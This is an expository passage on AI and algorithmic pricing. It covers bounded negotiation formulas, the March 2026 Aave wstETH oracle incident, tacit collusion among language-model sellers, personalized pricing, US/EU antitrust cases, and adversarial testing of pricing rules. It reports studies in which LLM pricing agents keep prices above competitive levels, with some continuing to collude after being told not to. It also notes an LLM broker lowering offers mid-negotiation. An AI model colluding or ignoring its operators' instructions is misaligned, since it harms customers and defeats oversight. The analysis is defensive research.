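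The pricing model can change the target during a negotiation, which can make the formula produce a lower offer than the last one. Suppose the target is $1,030 and the broker offers $1,006 in round two, then the target rises to $1,080. The formula now gives $1,003 for round three, so the broker would lower its offer even though its budget had grown. To prevent this, the code finds the first whole-numbered position on the new curve where the price is at least as high as the last offer, and continues from there with $1,007. If the new target is below the last offer, the broker keeps that offer unchanged.

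Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own offers. They tested both against the same five types of scripted carrier.

| Carrier's style | Deals closed by the formula | Deals closed by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100% | 97.6% |
| Gives ground only near the deadline | 100% | 97.1% |
| Copies the broker's concessions | 93.3% | about 60% (implied by the overall rate) |
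| Opens very high, then barely moves | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| All carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |

The overall difference could be chance, but the language model was clearly better at closing deals with the two most stubborn types. It paid more on the deals it closed, averaging 0.642 against the formula's 0.690 on a scale where 0 is the maximum rate and 1 the lowest. Multiplying these scores by the share of deals closed gives 0.444 for the formula and 0.447 for the model, effectively a tie. A broker who must pay a penalty for every load left behind would therefore have done better with the language model.

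The model also lowered its offer an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, while the formula never did. The model's prompt had not told it to avoid lowering offers. Carriers can see this as bad faith, and real carriers might have punished it more than the scripted ones did.

Separating the language model from the pricing code limits what a carrier can gain by arguing, because the code never reads the carrier's messages. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a defense against malicious instructions but did not test it with attacks. In a real chat, an offer such as "I could do it for twenty-four hundred" still has to be converted into a number. If the language model misreads this as 1,400, the code may accept a price the carrier never offered. Both sides should therefore confirm the figure on a form before it binds them, and the software, not the language model, should insert the price into the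 outgoing message.

### What bounds cost

The formula lost some deals because of its rules. In the larger test with scripted carriers, it had to hold an offer above a newly lowered target in 3.2% of negotiations, and 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall. Part of that gap is probably because most of the holds came on loads where the lowest rate and the maximum were close together, which left little room to negotiate.

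Counterparties can also learn where a bound is. Carriers who conceded only near the deadline did better against the formula than cooperative ones, and the broker's score fell from 0.813 to 0.666. A carrier who knew the formula could wait for round ten, when the offer reaches the target. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed limits prevent some deals and that an opponent who worked out the floor might settle at that price.

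An opponent's gain from manipulating the model depends on what the code does when it blocks a price. Suppose a shop lists an item at 100 with a floor of 80, and a customer persuades the model to accept 50. If the code replaces 50 with the floor, the customer still gets a discount of 20, and so will anyone else who makes an absurd demand. If the code returns to the list price, the customer gains nothing. The model can still agree to prices between 80 and 100, so the shop should also cap how many discounted sales it makes in a day.

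Rate limits cost money when the market really moves. Nguyen and colleagues mention a day in 2026 when diesel futures rose 14% after shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. A fuel seller limited to price changes of 3% every six hours would need five moves to catch up, and would sell below market price for a full day. When a rate limit keeps blocking moves in the same direction, the code should cut the volume on offer and alert a person.

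### The Aave incident of March 10, 2026

Bounds can also cause losses by interacting with each other. Aave runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers deposit one crypto asset as collateral and borrow another. An *oracle*, the industry's name for a price feed, values the collateral, and the program then calculates each borrower's *health factor*:

collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt.

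The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that may count towards the loan, for example 95%. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more than they repaid. This is *liquidation*, and the extra collateral is the *liquidation bonus*. A health factor of 1 is an acceptance threshold, and the oracle's price determines which borrowers fall below it.

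The asset in this case was wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest. As the interest builds up, one wstETH is worth more and more units of a related token, stETH. The ratio was about 1.229 in March 2026 and rose by less than 0.1% a week. Someone who could inflate it could borrow against value that did not exist, so Aave caps it with a mechanism called the Correlated Asset Price Oracle, or CAPO:

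cap = reference ratio × (1 + yearly growth limit × years since the reference date).

Aave uses the live ratio or the cap, whichever is lower. The growth limit is higher than real growth, so the cap gets looser over time unless someone updates the reference. Aave therefore activated an automated agent, run by the risk-management firm Chaos Labs, to update it. Under Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, a framework that Aave's token holders approved in November 2025, separate programs check the size and timing of each change before it takes effect. The limit for the reference ratio was 3% every three days.

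The *Post-Mortem* that Chaos Labs published after the incident gives the numbers:

1. The agent looked up the ratio from seven days earlier, 1.2282, and tried to make it the new reference.
2. The stored reference was 1.1572. Reaching 1.2282 needed a rise of 6.1%, but the rate limit allowed only 3%, so the reference rose to 1.1919.
3. The rate limit did not apply to the reference date, which moved to March 3, seven days earlier, as planned.
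4. The formula allowed for only seven days of growth and gave a cap of about 1.1939.
5. That was below the live ratio, so Aave used the cap and valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

The yearly growth limit of 8.72% that Chaos Labs originally recommended reproduces the result in step 4: 1.1919 × (1 + 0.0872 × 7/365) = 1.1939. Records in a later proposal by LlamaRisk (2026), Aave's other risk-management firm, show that wstETH had last been worth about 1.19 in January 2025. The update had in effect treated a ratio about 14 months old as if it were a week old.

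A borrower with a health factor of 1.02 suddenly dropped to 0.99. Liquidators took roughly 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) values this at about $26 million. Two of Aave's markets, Core and Prime, shared the price feed, so one update affected both.

The worst-case formula closely matches the actual loss. The volume was 10,938 × 1.229, or about 13,440 ether (ETH), and 2.85% of that is 383 ETH. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) put the borrowers' loss from the low price at 382.76 ETH. Liquidation bonuses cost them another 130 ETH, so a builder should add to the formula any fees and penalties that a wrong price would trigger.

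### The response and the competing explanations

LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but it later counted more than four hours of low prices in its application to renew its contract. Chaos Labs cut the wstETH borrowing cap in each market to 1, since an undervalued asset is cheap to borrow. That could not protect people who had already used wstETH as collateral. They needed the price corrected, which Chaos Labs did by changing the reference by hand. Four days after the incident, ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed returning the caps to 180,000 and 70,000.

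Aave made no bad loans. TokenLogic proposed that Aave's treasury pay the borrowers about 513 ETH. Refunds and fees recovered 155 ETH of this, and one trader who had profited returned another 42 ETH, leaving the treasury to cover about 317 ETH. One commenter supported paying the borrowers but wanted the responsible firm to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors who never pay for their mistakes have little reason to test carefully.

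In a follow-up to its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but denied that the design was at fault. It blamed a rare case in which the reference had gone more than a year without an update, and said regular updates would prevent the mismatch. But old references were the reason for activating the agent, and this was its first update, so it was bound to start with a reference that needed a large correction.

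LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* is more convincing on this point. The program's 3% limit was known and fixed, so any simulation of the update would have shown the failure. A simple check that the new cap was above the live ratio would also have caught it. LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome because it was asking for a role in approving such changes, but the arithmetic supports its argument. LlamaRisk also called for reviews of what each agent could do with the most extreme update its limits permit.

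In the 2025 discussion of the agent, LlamaRisk had already warned that limits could hold a cap too low. If an asset's interest rate rose from 10% to 30%, the cap could lag behind the asset because the yearly growth limit could rise by only a tenth every three days. Catching up would take 12 updates, or more than a month. The warning concerned a different setting from the one that failed, but the problem was similar.

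Each bound in the Aave incident worked as its designers intended. The rate limit held the ratio to 3%, and the cap held the price below its maximum. The combination was wrong because one limit changed only one of two values that had to stay consistent. Builders should therefore test bounds in combination, starting from old and extreme settings as well as normal ones.

Two design changes would also have prevented the loss. The first is to reject the whole update if any part of it exceeds a limit. The old cap would have stayed too loose, but nobody would have lost their collateral that day. The second, which Chaos Labs planned to make, is to adjust the date to match whatever ratio the limit allows, so that the two stay consistent.

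The second safeguard is to limit the final price as well as the inputs. An asset that normally gains less than 0.1% a week should not lose 2.85% in one step without a person reviewing the change. Chaos Labs objected to a similar suggestion, a mechanism to pause liquidations after an unusual fall, because the cap must sometimes sit below the live ratio to reject a manipulated price. That objection doesn't apply to a check made only when someone changes the cap. If an attacker has already inflated the live ratio, the check will block the change and leave the old cap in place. Chaos Labs planned such a check, which would require any new cap to exceed the current ratio plus some expected growth.

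### When the caps went stale

Chaos Labs left Aave the following month. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* reports disagreements over its budget and role. Chaos Labs' automated updates stopped on April 8, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*. Since then, changes to the caps have needed signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, which develops the service.

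By late April, many caps were instead too high. LlamaRisk found that the cap for sUSDe, another interest-bearing token, was 52% above its real ratio on Aave's main market, because the reference was 458 days old and the growth limit was 50% a year. With a liquidation threshold of 94%, an attacker who inflated the ratio to the cap could have borrowed up to 143% of the collateral's real value. Some other references were more than 800 days old. Aave's program rejected new references dated more than 180 days in the past, but it checked the date only when someone submitted an update, so existing references never expired. LlamaRisk proposed refreshing 21 references and cutting the growth limit for sUSDe to 11.17%.

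In May, token holders voted to renew LlamaRisk's contract, which includes building a replacement for the CAPO agent. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* describes the system LlamaRisk wants to use, starting with a different kind of asset that pays a fixed amount on a set date. The proposal limits how far the oracle price can fall in one step and requires a wait between steps, but lets the price rise to its target at once, because only a fall can trigger liquidations. Limiting only falls is reasonable for an asset that is never priced above its final payment, but the ratio for wstETH has no such ceiling, so its cap will need protection in both directions.

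## Limits that protect counterparties and competition

Hard limits on prices, price changes and volume protect the pricing system's owner. A hotel whose software never prices below cost, and never changes a rate by more than 3% at a time, can still charge far more than it would if rival hotels' software tried to undercut it. It can also charge the most to guests who have no time to look elsewhere.

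### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two sellers have a cost of 2 per unit and can charge either 6 or 8. In the demand model of Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a seller loses sales when it raises its own price and gains them when its rival does. With invented numbers, each seller's sales are 14 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price), which gives these profits per round:

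| | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Charge 8 | 24 | 36 |

In a single round, a seller earns more at 6 whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that the two sellers compete every week, and each will charge 6 forever once the other has cut its price. A cut from 8 then earns an extra 4 once and loses 4 in every later round, so it is profitable only if the seller's discount factor is below 0.50. Two patient sellers can therefore keep the price at 8 without communicating. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, which is mostly legal.

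An impatient seller cuts its price because it prefers the quick gain. Poor information also makes high prices harder to hold. If a seller notices its rival's cuts in only one round out of four, the rival will keep its price at 8 only if its discount factor is at least 0.80.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn by trial and error to charge high prices and to answer a price cut with a cut of their own. But the programs began by pricing at random, which few firms would tolerate. Language models price sensibly from the start, and Fish and colleagues later found that sellers based on GPT-4 kept prices high when told only to maximize profit.

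### When language-model sellers keep prices high

Keppo and colleagues tested how well such collusion persists when the sellers differ. Their sellers mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons step by step. Each round, a seller received its own price, sales and profit, but not the demand formula. The researchers set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximize profit, and controlled how much of its rivals' price history it received.

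| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient model, one trial-and-error learner | 8% |
| One larger patient model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

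Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on high prices but then charged even more, so adding one competitor does not guarantee lower prices.

How a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and theory predicts prices near cost. Models that read the raw price history and set one price each round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when models instead received a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, returned probabilities for different prices.

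When a model given the raw history competed against one that wasn't shown its rival's prices, the first often set a very high price and the second learned to stay just below it. Both prices could remain above cost. A firm that tests a model with one interface and deploys it with another therefore hasn't tested how the model will set prices once deployed.

Telling a model not to collude is an unreliable safeguard. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. But *Position* (2026), a conference paper on AI agents in markets, reports that DeepSeek-R1 sellers kept colluding even when told not to.

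### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even if no seller retaliates. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) cites work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showing that this can happen when one seller leads and another follows, even though neither seller's algorithm contains a threat.

For example, suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing, and customers will pay up to 1. The leader picks its prices at random, so that the chance of its price being above p is 0.37/p for any p from 0.37 up to, but not including, 1. It charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. A follower who charges p sells with probability 0.37/p, so it earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range. It gains nothing by cutting its price, so it may as well stay just below 1. Customers then pay 0.74 on average, even though the leader never reacts to the follower.

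The follower in this example has no regret in the ordinary sense, because no other fixed price would have earned it more. A stricter measure is *swap regret*, which measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another throughout, such as charging 0.80 every time it charged 0.90. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two sellers of identical goods earn almost no profit in the end if each seller's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero. Where rival sellers also use software, a builder should prefer a learner guaranteed to meet this stricter condition.

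A pricing algorithm's no-regret guarantee may not apply when it competes with other sellers. UCB, a common learning rule, is a no-regret learner when demand follows a fixed pattern, but a rival that keeps changing its price breaks that assumption. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

Even learners that become competitive can take too long to do so. Markets in which every seller learned only from its own results took a median of about 600,000 rounds to become competitive, or 68 years at one price change an hour. When sellers used their rivals' visible prices to calculate what each alternative price would have earned, markets became competitive within 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months. Public price data can therefore speed up competition, although the same data helped language models keep prices high.

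### What a few simpler sellers can do

Some sellers will go on setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that one such seller can bring down a high price. They assume that the AI sellers have settled into an equilibrium, that the cheapest seller gets every sale, and that a person pricing by hand does about as well as a no-regret learner. If a seller who earned no more than the median switches to pricing by hand, the average price over a long period can be at most

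(ln N + 1) / N,

where N is the number of sellers and 1 is the highest possible price. That is 0.52 with five sellers and 0.33 with ten.

The proof uses the fact that a no-regret seller always earns a sizeable share of the market's profit, however many rivals it has. If ten sellers share a price of 1, a typical one earns about 0.10 per round. If one of them switched to a no-regret algorithm and the price stayed high, it would earn much more than that. It would therefore have had a reason to switch already, so the market would not have been in equilibrium.

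With M people pricing by hand, the limit is M/e^(M−1), regardless of the number of AI sellers. That is 0.41 for three people and 0.09 for five. These limits can fail if the AI sellers can tell which rivals are people and adapt to them. Collina and colleagues show that the price can then stay high in a market of any size.

Regulators could also require some sellers to compete. Deshpande and Jacobson simulated firms that choose how much to produce, with total output setting the price. Firms run by GPT-4 produced too little, and prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level according to the paper's main text, or three times according to its abstract ("200% above"). When the researchers made only the few largest firms choose their most profitable response to recent market results, prices returned to the competitive level.

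A builder can apply the same idea as a price ceiling. If the two sellers in the example could charge any price instead of just 6 or 8, a seller whose rival charges 8 would earn the most in the current round by charging 6.50. If both sellers respond this way each round, the price falls from 8 to 6.50, then 6.13, then 6.03. Code outside the model can estimate this short-run best price and block any price well above it. The owner gives up some profit, 4 out of 36 per round in this example, and the ceiling needs some slack because demand estimates are often wrong.

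### How far the simulations carry over

Sceptics argue that these markets are too simple. Real firms face uncertain demand, different costs, new competitors and risks to their reputation. Telling a model to maximize profit over many rounds in a small closed market may also push it towards textbook collusion. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) gives another reason for doubt, finding that better demand forecasts make it more tempting to undercut rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot.

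*Position* replies that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. That is true, but it doesn't show which features matter more. Keppo and colleagues found that ordinary differences between firms removed at least half of the price increase, which partly supports the sceptics.

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins at German petrol stations only where all local competitors had adopted them. Keppo and colleagues say language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce public data on a similar scale. The risk is therefore greatest in markets with two to four sellers who all use similar software, and much lower elsewhere.

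### Personalized prices

A setter can also harm customers without help from its rivals. *Personalized pricing* means using data about a customer to estimate what they will pay and setting their price accordingly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), who estimated that personalized pricing would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price and cut customers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of customers would have paid less.

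Charging customers different prices can leave them worse off as a group even when most of them get a lower price. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and six customers value it at 45, two at 120 and two at 200. The most profitable single price is 120, at which four people buy and receive a total of 160 in value beyond what they pay. If the seller instead charges the three groups 40, 120 and 180, everyone buys and six people are offered a lower price, but the total gain falls to 70. The loss falls on the two customers who value the product most, who may be in urgent need of it rather than rich.

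A short trial can make personalized pricing look more profitable than it is. Xie cites work by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the firm's most valuable customers reacted most strongly.

There is little evidence on how common personalized pricing is. A European Commission study in 2018 found different prices in about 6% of comparisons of identical products, and the difference was usually less than 2%. In January 2025, the FTC reported that the suppliers of pricing tools it had examined served at least 250 businesses, but this doesn't show how many of them set individual prices. Different prices for one product don't prove personalization either, because a seller can test prices without using personal data, as Instacart says it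 did. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare many accounts that differ only in their personal data.

Developers can limit harm to counterparties by capping the gap between the highest and lowest prices for the same item at the same time. The system should also not use data that mainly reveals a counterparty's urgency or lack of alternatives, such as a low phone battery or a recent bereavement.

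### AI shoppers and complicated fees

Shoppers increasingly use software to compare offers, and sellers can profit from its mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) tested this in a simulated subscription market. Two sellers each chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe the same fees. The clearest description stated the rules directly, while the most complicated used annual and per-100-unit amounts that the shopper had to convert.

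Such contracts take some work to compare. Suppose a 12-month plan has a setup fee of 20, a monthly charge of 30, a monthly fee of 10 for heavy use and a monthly credit of 5. It costs 20 + 12 × (30 + 10 − 5), or 440. A markup of 8 a month raises the total to 536.

Ning gave one AI shopper a calculator and another the correct total for each offer. The shopper with the calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. Ning then worked out which markups and descriptions the sellers would choose when facing each shopper, considering only outcomes in which neither seller could gain by changing its choice. In the worst of these outcomes for the customer, the customer's surplus was 32.92 with the calculator and 53.06 with the disclosed totals.

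A more accurate shopper can do worse because sellers respond to where it makes mistakes. If its few mistakes are on offers with large markups, sellers have much more reason to raise prices than they do with a shopper that often confuses two cheap offers.

The reversal is uncertain, because when Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the advantage of disclosed totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77. Those choices were also calculated, not made by firms that had learned to exploit anyone. Still, a buyer's agent should be tested on offers designed to mislead it before anyone relies on its accuracy score. On the seller's side, the setter should state the full cost for the customer's expected use as a single number, and the learning system should have no control over how the fees are described.

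### Proving restraint to a buyer's agent

A seller that limits itself may want to prove it, so that buyers' agents don't reject its offers out of suspicion. Xie's theoretical model separates four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence about | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate | What the owner authorized the setter to do | Whether the setter obeyed |
| The data | Which declared types of data the setter used or left out | What it did with them |
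| The execution | The promised rule produced this price | Whether the rule's estimate of value was right |
| The outcome | Later feedback belongs to a real transaction | Whether the price was fair |

A claim that a price is restrained usually needs all of the first three. Xie multiplies their coverage, so if each covers 90% of what the buyer needs to know, together they cover only 73%.

A seller can prove that it kept a pricing promise and still lose the sale. Suppose it promises to leave the buyer 20% of an item's value, and the buyer's agent demands 20%. The seller's software estimates the value at 100 and charges 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay at most 72, so it refuses.

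Evidence can also help the seller charge more. If the seller proves that its data pointed to a high value, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate and accept a higher price. A buyer worried about exploitation should therefore ask for evidence about the rule and the data it excluded, rather than about the seller's estimate. Nobody has yet tested Xie's proposal in a real market.

### US law on shared pricing software

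US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sellers who merely observe each other and charge similar prices haven't made an agreement. Cases are harder when competitors use the same pricing software, because they could be coordinating through its supplier.

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) concerns casino-hotels in Atlantic City that used software from Cendyn. Guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private prices and occupancy figures, and that the software combined these to recommend room rates. The hotels allegedly followed its recommendations 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a rate, and Cendyn allegedly scored each hotel on how often it did so. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. The court found this suspicious because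 a casino with empty rooms also loses gamblers, so a hotel acting alone would have had good reason to cut its rates.

On July 29, 2026, the court ruled that the case could go ahead. It did not find that the hotels had colluded, or that the software works as the guests allege. The guests now have to produce evidence.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, and as a break with the Ninth Circuit. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Las Vegas hotel guests over software from the same company. Its opinion, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (published on FindLaw), holds that hotels don't restrain competition merely by buying separate licenses for the same software. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

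The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and they did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its analysis might be different if Cendyn had shared such data. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that pooling competitors' private data separates the cases that survive from those that fail.

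Settlements over rent-setting software impose similar limits. The federal government sued RealPage, which supplies the software to landlords, in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the software may use only a landlord's own data and public information to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from leases still in effect. The Justice Department also required a court-appointed monitor and barred RealPage from discussing market trends based on private data at customer meetings. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

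Landlords have settled too. A judge approved Greystar's federal settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor agreed to pay $7 million to settle with nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

A setter's owner can meet most of these demands by technical means. The live pricing system should have no access to competitors' private data, and the owner should keep records that prove it. Staff should be able to reject a recommended price without asking the supplier. The 12-month rule suits leases that last a year, so a firm in another industry should instead check whether the data still reveals anything about its rivals' current prices.

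### State, EU and UK rules

Some US states go further. Since January 2026, California has banned businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. The law covers algorithms that use any competitor data, including public data, so a firm that meets the RealPage terms could still break it. California also made these cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

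New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. Since November 2025, it has also required most businesses that set individual prices using a customer's personal data to display a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more than others.

Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. This requirement took effect after the UK left the EU. The European Commission's 2023 competition guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm is liable for what its algorithm does.

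European courts can also infer an agreement from silence. In 2016, the EU's highest court ruled on Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator had messaged agencies to announce a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless they distanced themselves from it. The same year, the UK's competition authority fined a poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Both cases depended on some contact between people, and neither involved software that had learned to collude by itself.

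### Certifying AI agents before they set prices

*Position* argues that this leaves a gap, because if AI sellers can keep prices high without communicating, there is no agreement for a court to find. The sellers' written reasoning may not help either, since another language model could not tell from it whether the paper's researchers had steered them towards very collusive or very competitive pricing. *Position* therefore proposes requiring firms to certify reasoning agents, based on their behaviour in realistic simulations, before letting them make market decisions.

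There is a strong case for testing an agent's behavior, because neither its prompt nor its reasoning reliably shows how it will price. But a general certificate for a model would prove little, because Bichler and colleagues found that results depended on the interface, and Keppo and colleagues found that they depended on the rivals. With three interfaces, five types of rival and four market sizes, a tester would have to run 60 combinations and repeat them whenever the firm changed the model.

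Certification could also make collusion easier. If approval is expensive, many firms will buy the same few certified agents, and sellers will lose the differences that kept prices down in the experiments. Approval would also cost small firms the most relative to their sales, even though independent small sellers can help bring high prices down.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this cost. Regulators could require tests only from the largest sellers in markets with few competitors, and could test the whole pricing system instead of the model alone. Deshpande and Jacobson's results suggest that constraining a few large firms can be enough. Small sellers in crowded markets could be exempt from testing but still barred from using rivals' private data.

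## Testing against opponents before launch

Testing a new pricing rule by replaying past data can give badly wrong results, because bidders chose their bids under the old rule. Such a test might apply a new reserve to last month's bids and add up what the seller would have earned.

Suppose a website sells 100,000 ad slots a day to one bidder, whose value for each slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 cent. The old rule is a second-price auction with a fixed reserve of 0.20 cents, so the bidder bids its true value. The new rule re-estimates the best reserve every night from that day's bids, but never sets it below 0.20 cents. The table shows daily results once the reserve has settled.

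| Rule and bidder's behavior | Reserve (cents) | Seller's revenue | Bidder's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, truthful bids | 0.20 | $160 | $320 |
| New rule, replayed on the old bids | 0.50 | $250 | $125 |
| New rule, bidder halves every bid | 0.25 | $125 | $250 |
| New rule, bidder cuts every bid by 60% | 0.20 | $100 | $275 |
| New rule, bidder offers 0.20 for any slot worth at least that | 0.20 | $160 | $320 |

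Replay predicts a 56% rise in revenue, but if the bidder halves its bids, revenue falls 22% below the old level. Testing on held-back data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the bidder made those bids in response to the old rule too. A short live trial can also miss it if the trial ends before the bidder reacts. The trade publication AdExchanger describes this happening in real ad auctions, where floors that moved with the bids were very effective at raising revenue until buyers realized this and stopped bidding their true maximum.

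Replay is accurate when the new rule gives bidders no reason to change their bids. If the website permanently fixed the reserve at 0.50 cents, the bidder would keep bidding truthfully and the seller would actually earn $250.

### Simulating an opponent that knows the rule

A better test simulates counterparties who have values and choose their own bids:

1. Copy the whole pricing system, including its hard bounds, and choose several plausible patterns of demand.
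2. Run the copy with truthful counterparties and record what each side earns.
3. Replace one of them with an opponent that knows the rule and maximizes its own profit. Record its gain over truthful play and the seller's loss.
4. Repeat with different levels of patience, different budgets and different numbers of accounts.
5. Let several opponents act together.
6. Compare the worst result with a limit in money, chosen before the test.

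Drutsa defines the opponent in step 3 for auctions with several bidders. In every round, this opponent picks the strategy that maximizes its expected discounted surplus from that round on, given what it has seen and what it believes about its rivals.

For a simple rule and a single buyer, a program can calculate the buyer's best strategy exactly by working backwards from the last round. In that round, the buyer accepts any price below its value. In the round before, it weighs the surplus from buying now against the effect of each answer on the last price. The program repeats this comparison for each earlier round. Larger systems have too many possible histories for this method, so the tester can instead try known shading strategies and timed refusals, and train a neural network to look for better ones. The best strategy found this way gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could gain.

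If the website's bidder offers 0.20 cents, it gives up $125 of surplus for one day, while the reserve is still 0.50 cents, and then gains an extra $195 a day. This is worthwhile unless the bidder values a gain tomorrow at less than 39% of the same gain today. The test should include an opponent patient enough to value future gains as much as present ones, since a large advertiser may come close to that.

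An opponent's **budget** is how much it can afford to lose before its tactics pay off. In the earlier price experiment with a discount factor of 0.99, a buyer with a budget of only 1 in surplus could push the final price from 0.80 to 0.60, costing the seller 186. With a budget of 7, the buyer could push it to 0.20, costing the seller 571.

**Accounts.** When each bidder's reserve price was learned from the other bidders' bids, one fake account raised a bidder's surplus by 0.074 per auction. A second would add only about 0.005, because the first pushes the reserve most of the way down. A test that gave the bidder only their real account would have found no gain. Where a limit applies to each account, as with new borrowers, the gain can keep growing with every account, so the tester should add accounts until the gain levels off or another account would cost more than it brings in.

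Collusion needs a separate test. Personal reserve prices pass any test with a single dishonest bidder who has only one account, but two bidders who both halve their bids cut the seller's revenue in half. To find such pacts, the tester can train the opponents to maximize their combined profit. The tester should then check whether either bidder would earn more by breaking the pact, which would make it less of a threat.

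Groups of bidders can still manipulate prices in a market with many bidders. Feng and Lahaie (2021), in *Robust Clearing Price Mechanisms for Reserve Price Optimization*, study a common reserve price learned from everyone's bids. With ten similar bidders, their formula implies that one bidder who cuts its bids by 10% lowers the reserve by only about 1%, but five who make the same cut lower it by about 5%.

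### A pass mark in money

An opponent's gain indicates how hard someone will try to exploit the system, but it doesn't measure how much the seller could lose. The website's bidder gains most by offering 0.20 cents, which leaves the seller with the same $160 as before. A bidder who cuts every bid by 60% gains less but leaves the seller with only $100. The tester should therefore also search for the behavior that costs the seller most. This search should count only behavior that leaves the opponent at least as well off as truthful play, because otherwise the worst opponent would be one who stops buying.

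A reasonable pass mark is for the new rule to earn, against every opponent in the plan, at least as much as the best fixed price the seller could use instead, minus an allowance for the loss the seller is willing to risk. Even measured against the old reserve of 0.20 cents, with an allowance of $10 a day, the website's new rule fails because it earns $100 a day in the worst case and would need to earn $150. The new rule earns $250 a day when bids are truthful, so a seller who launches it anyway needs the chance of truthful bids to be at least 40% to match the old rule's average earnings.

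The pass mark should also cover effects on honest counterparties. If an opponent's tactics make other customers pay more, the tester should total the extra cost and hold it to a separate limit, because the seller's revenue may rise at the same time.

### Incentive-compatibility tests

A quicker test needs no trained opponent. The tester scales one bidder's bids slightly up and slightly down, lets the system learn from them, and checks which change leaves the bidder better off afterwards. This is how to measure the incentive index from the earlier discussion of revenue and honest bids. Let U(s) be the bidder's average surplus under the reserve that the seller learns after the bidder multiplies its bids by s. Let W be the average value the bidder receives while the seller is gathering those bids. For a small change α,

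index = 1 + (U(1 + α) − U(1 − α)) / (2αW).

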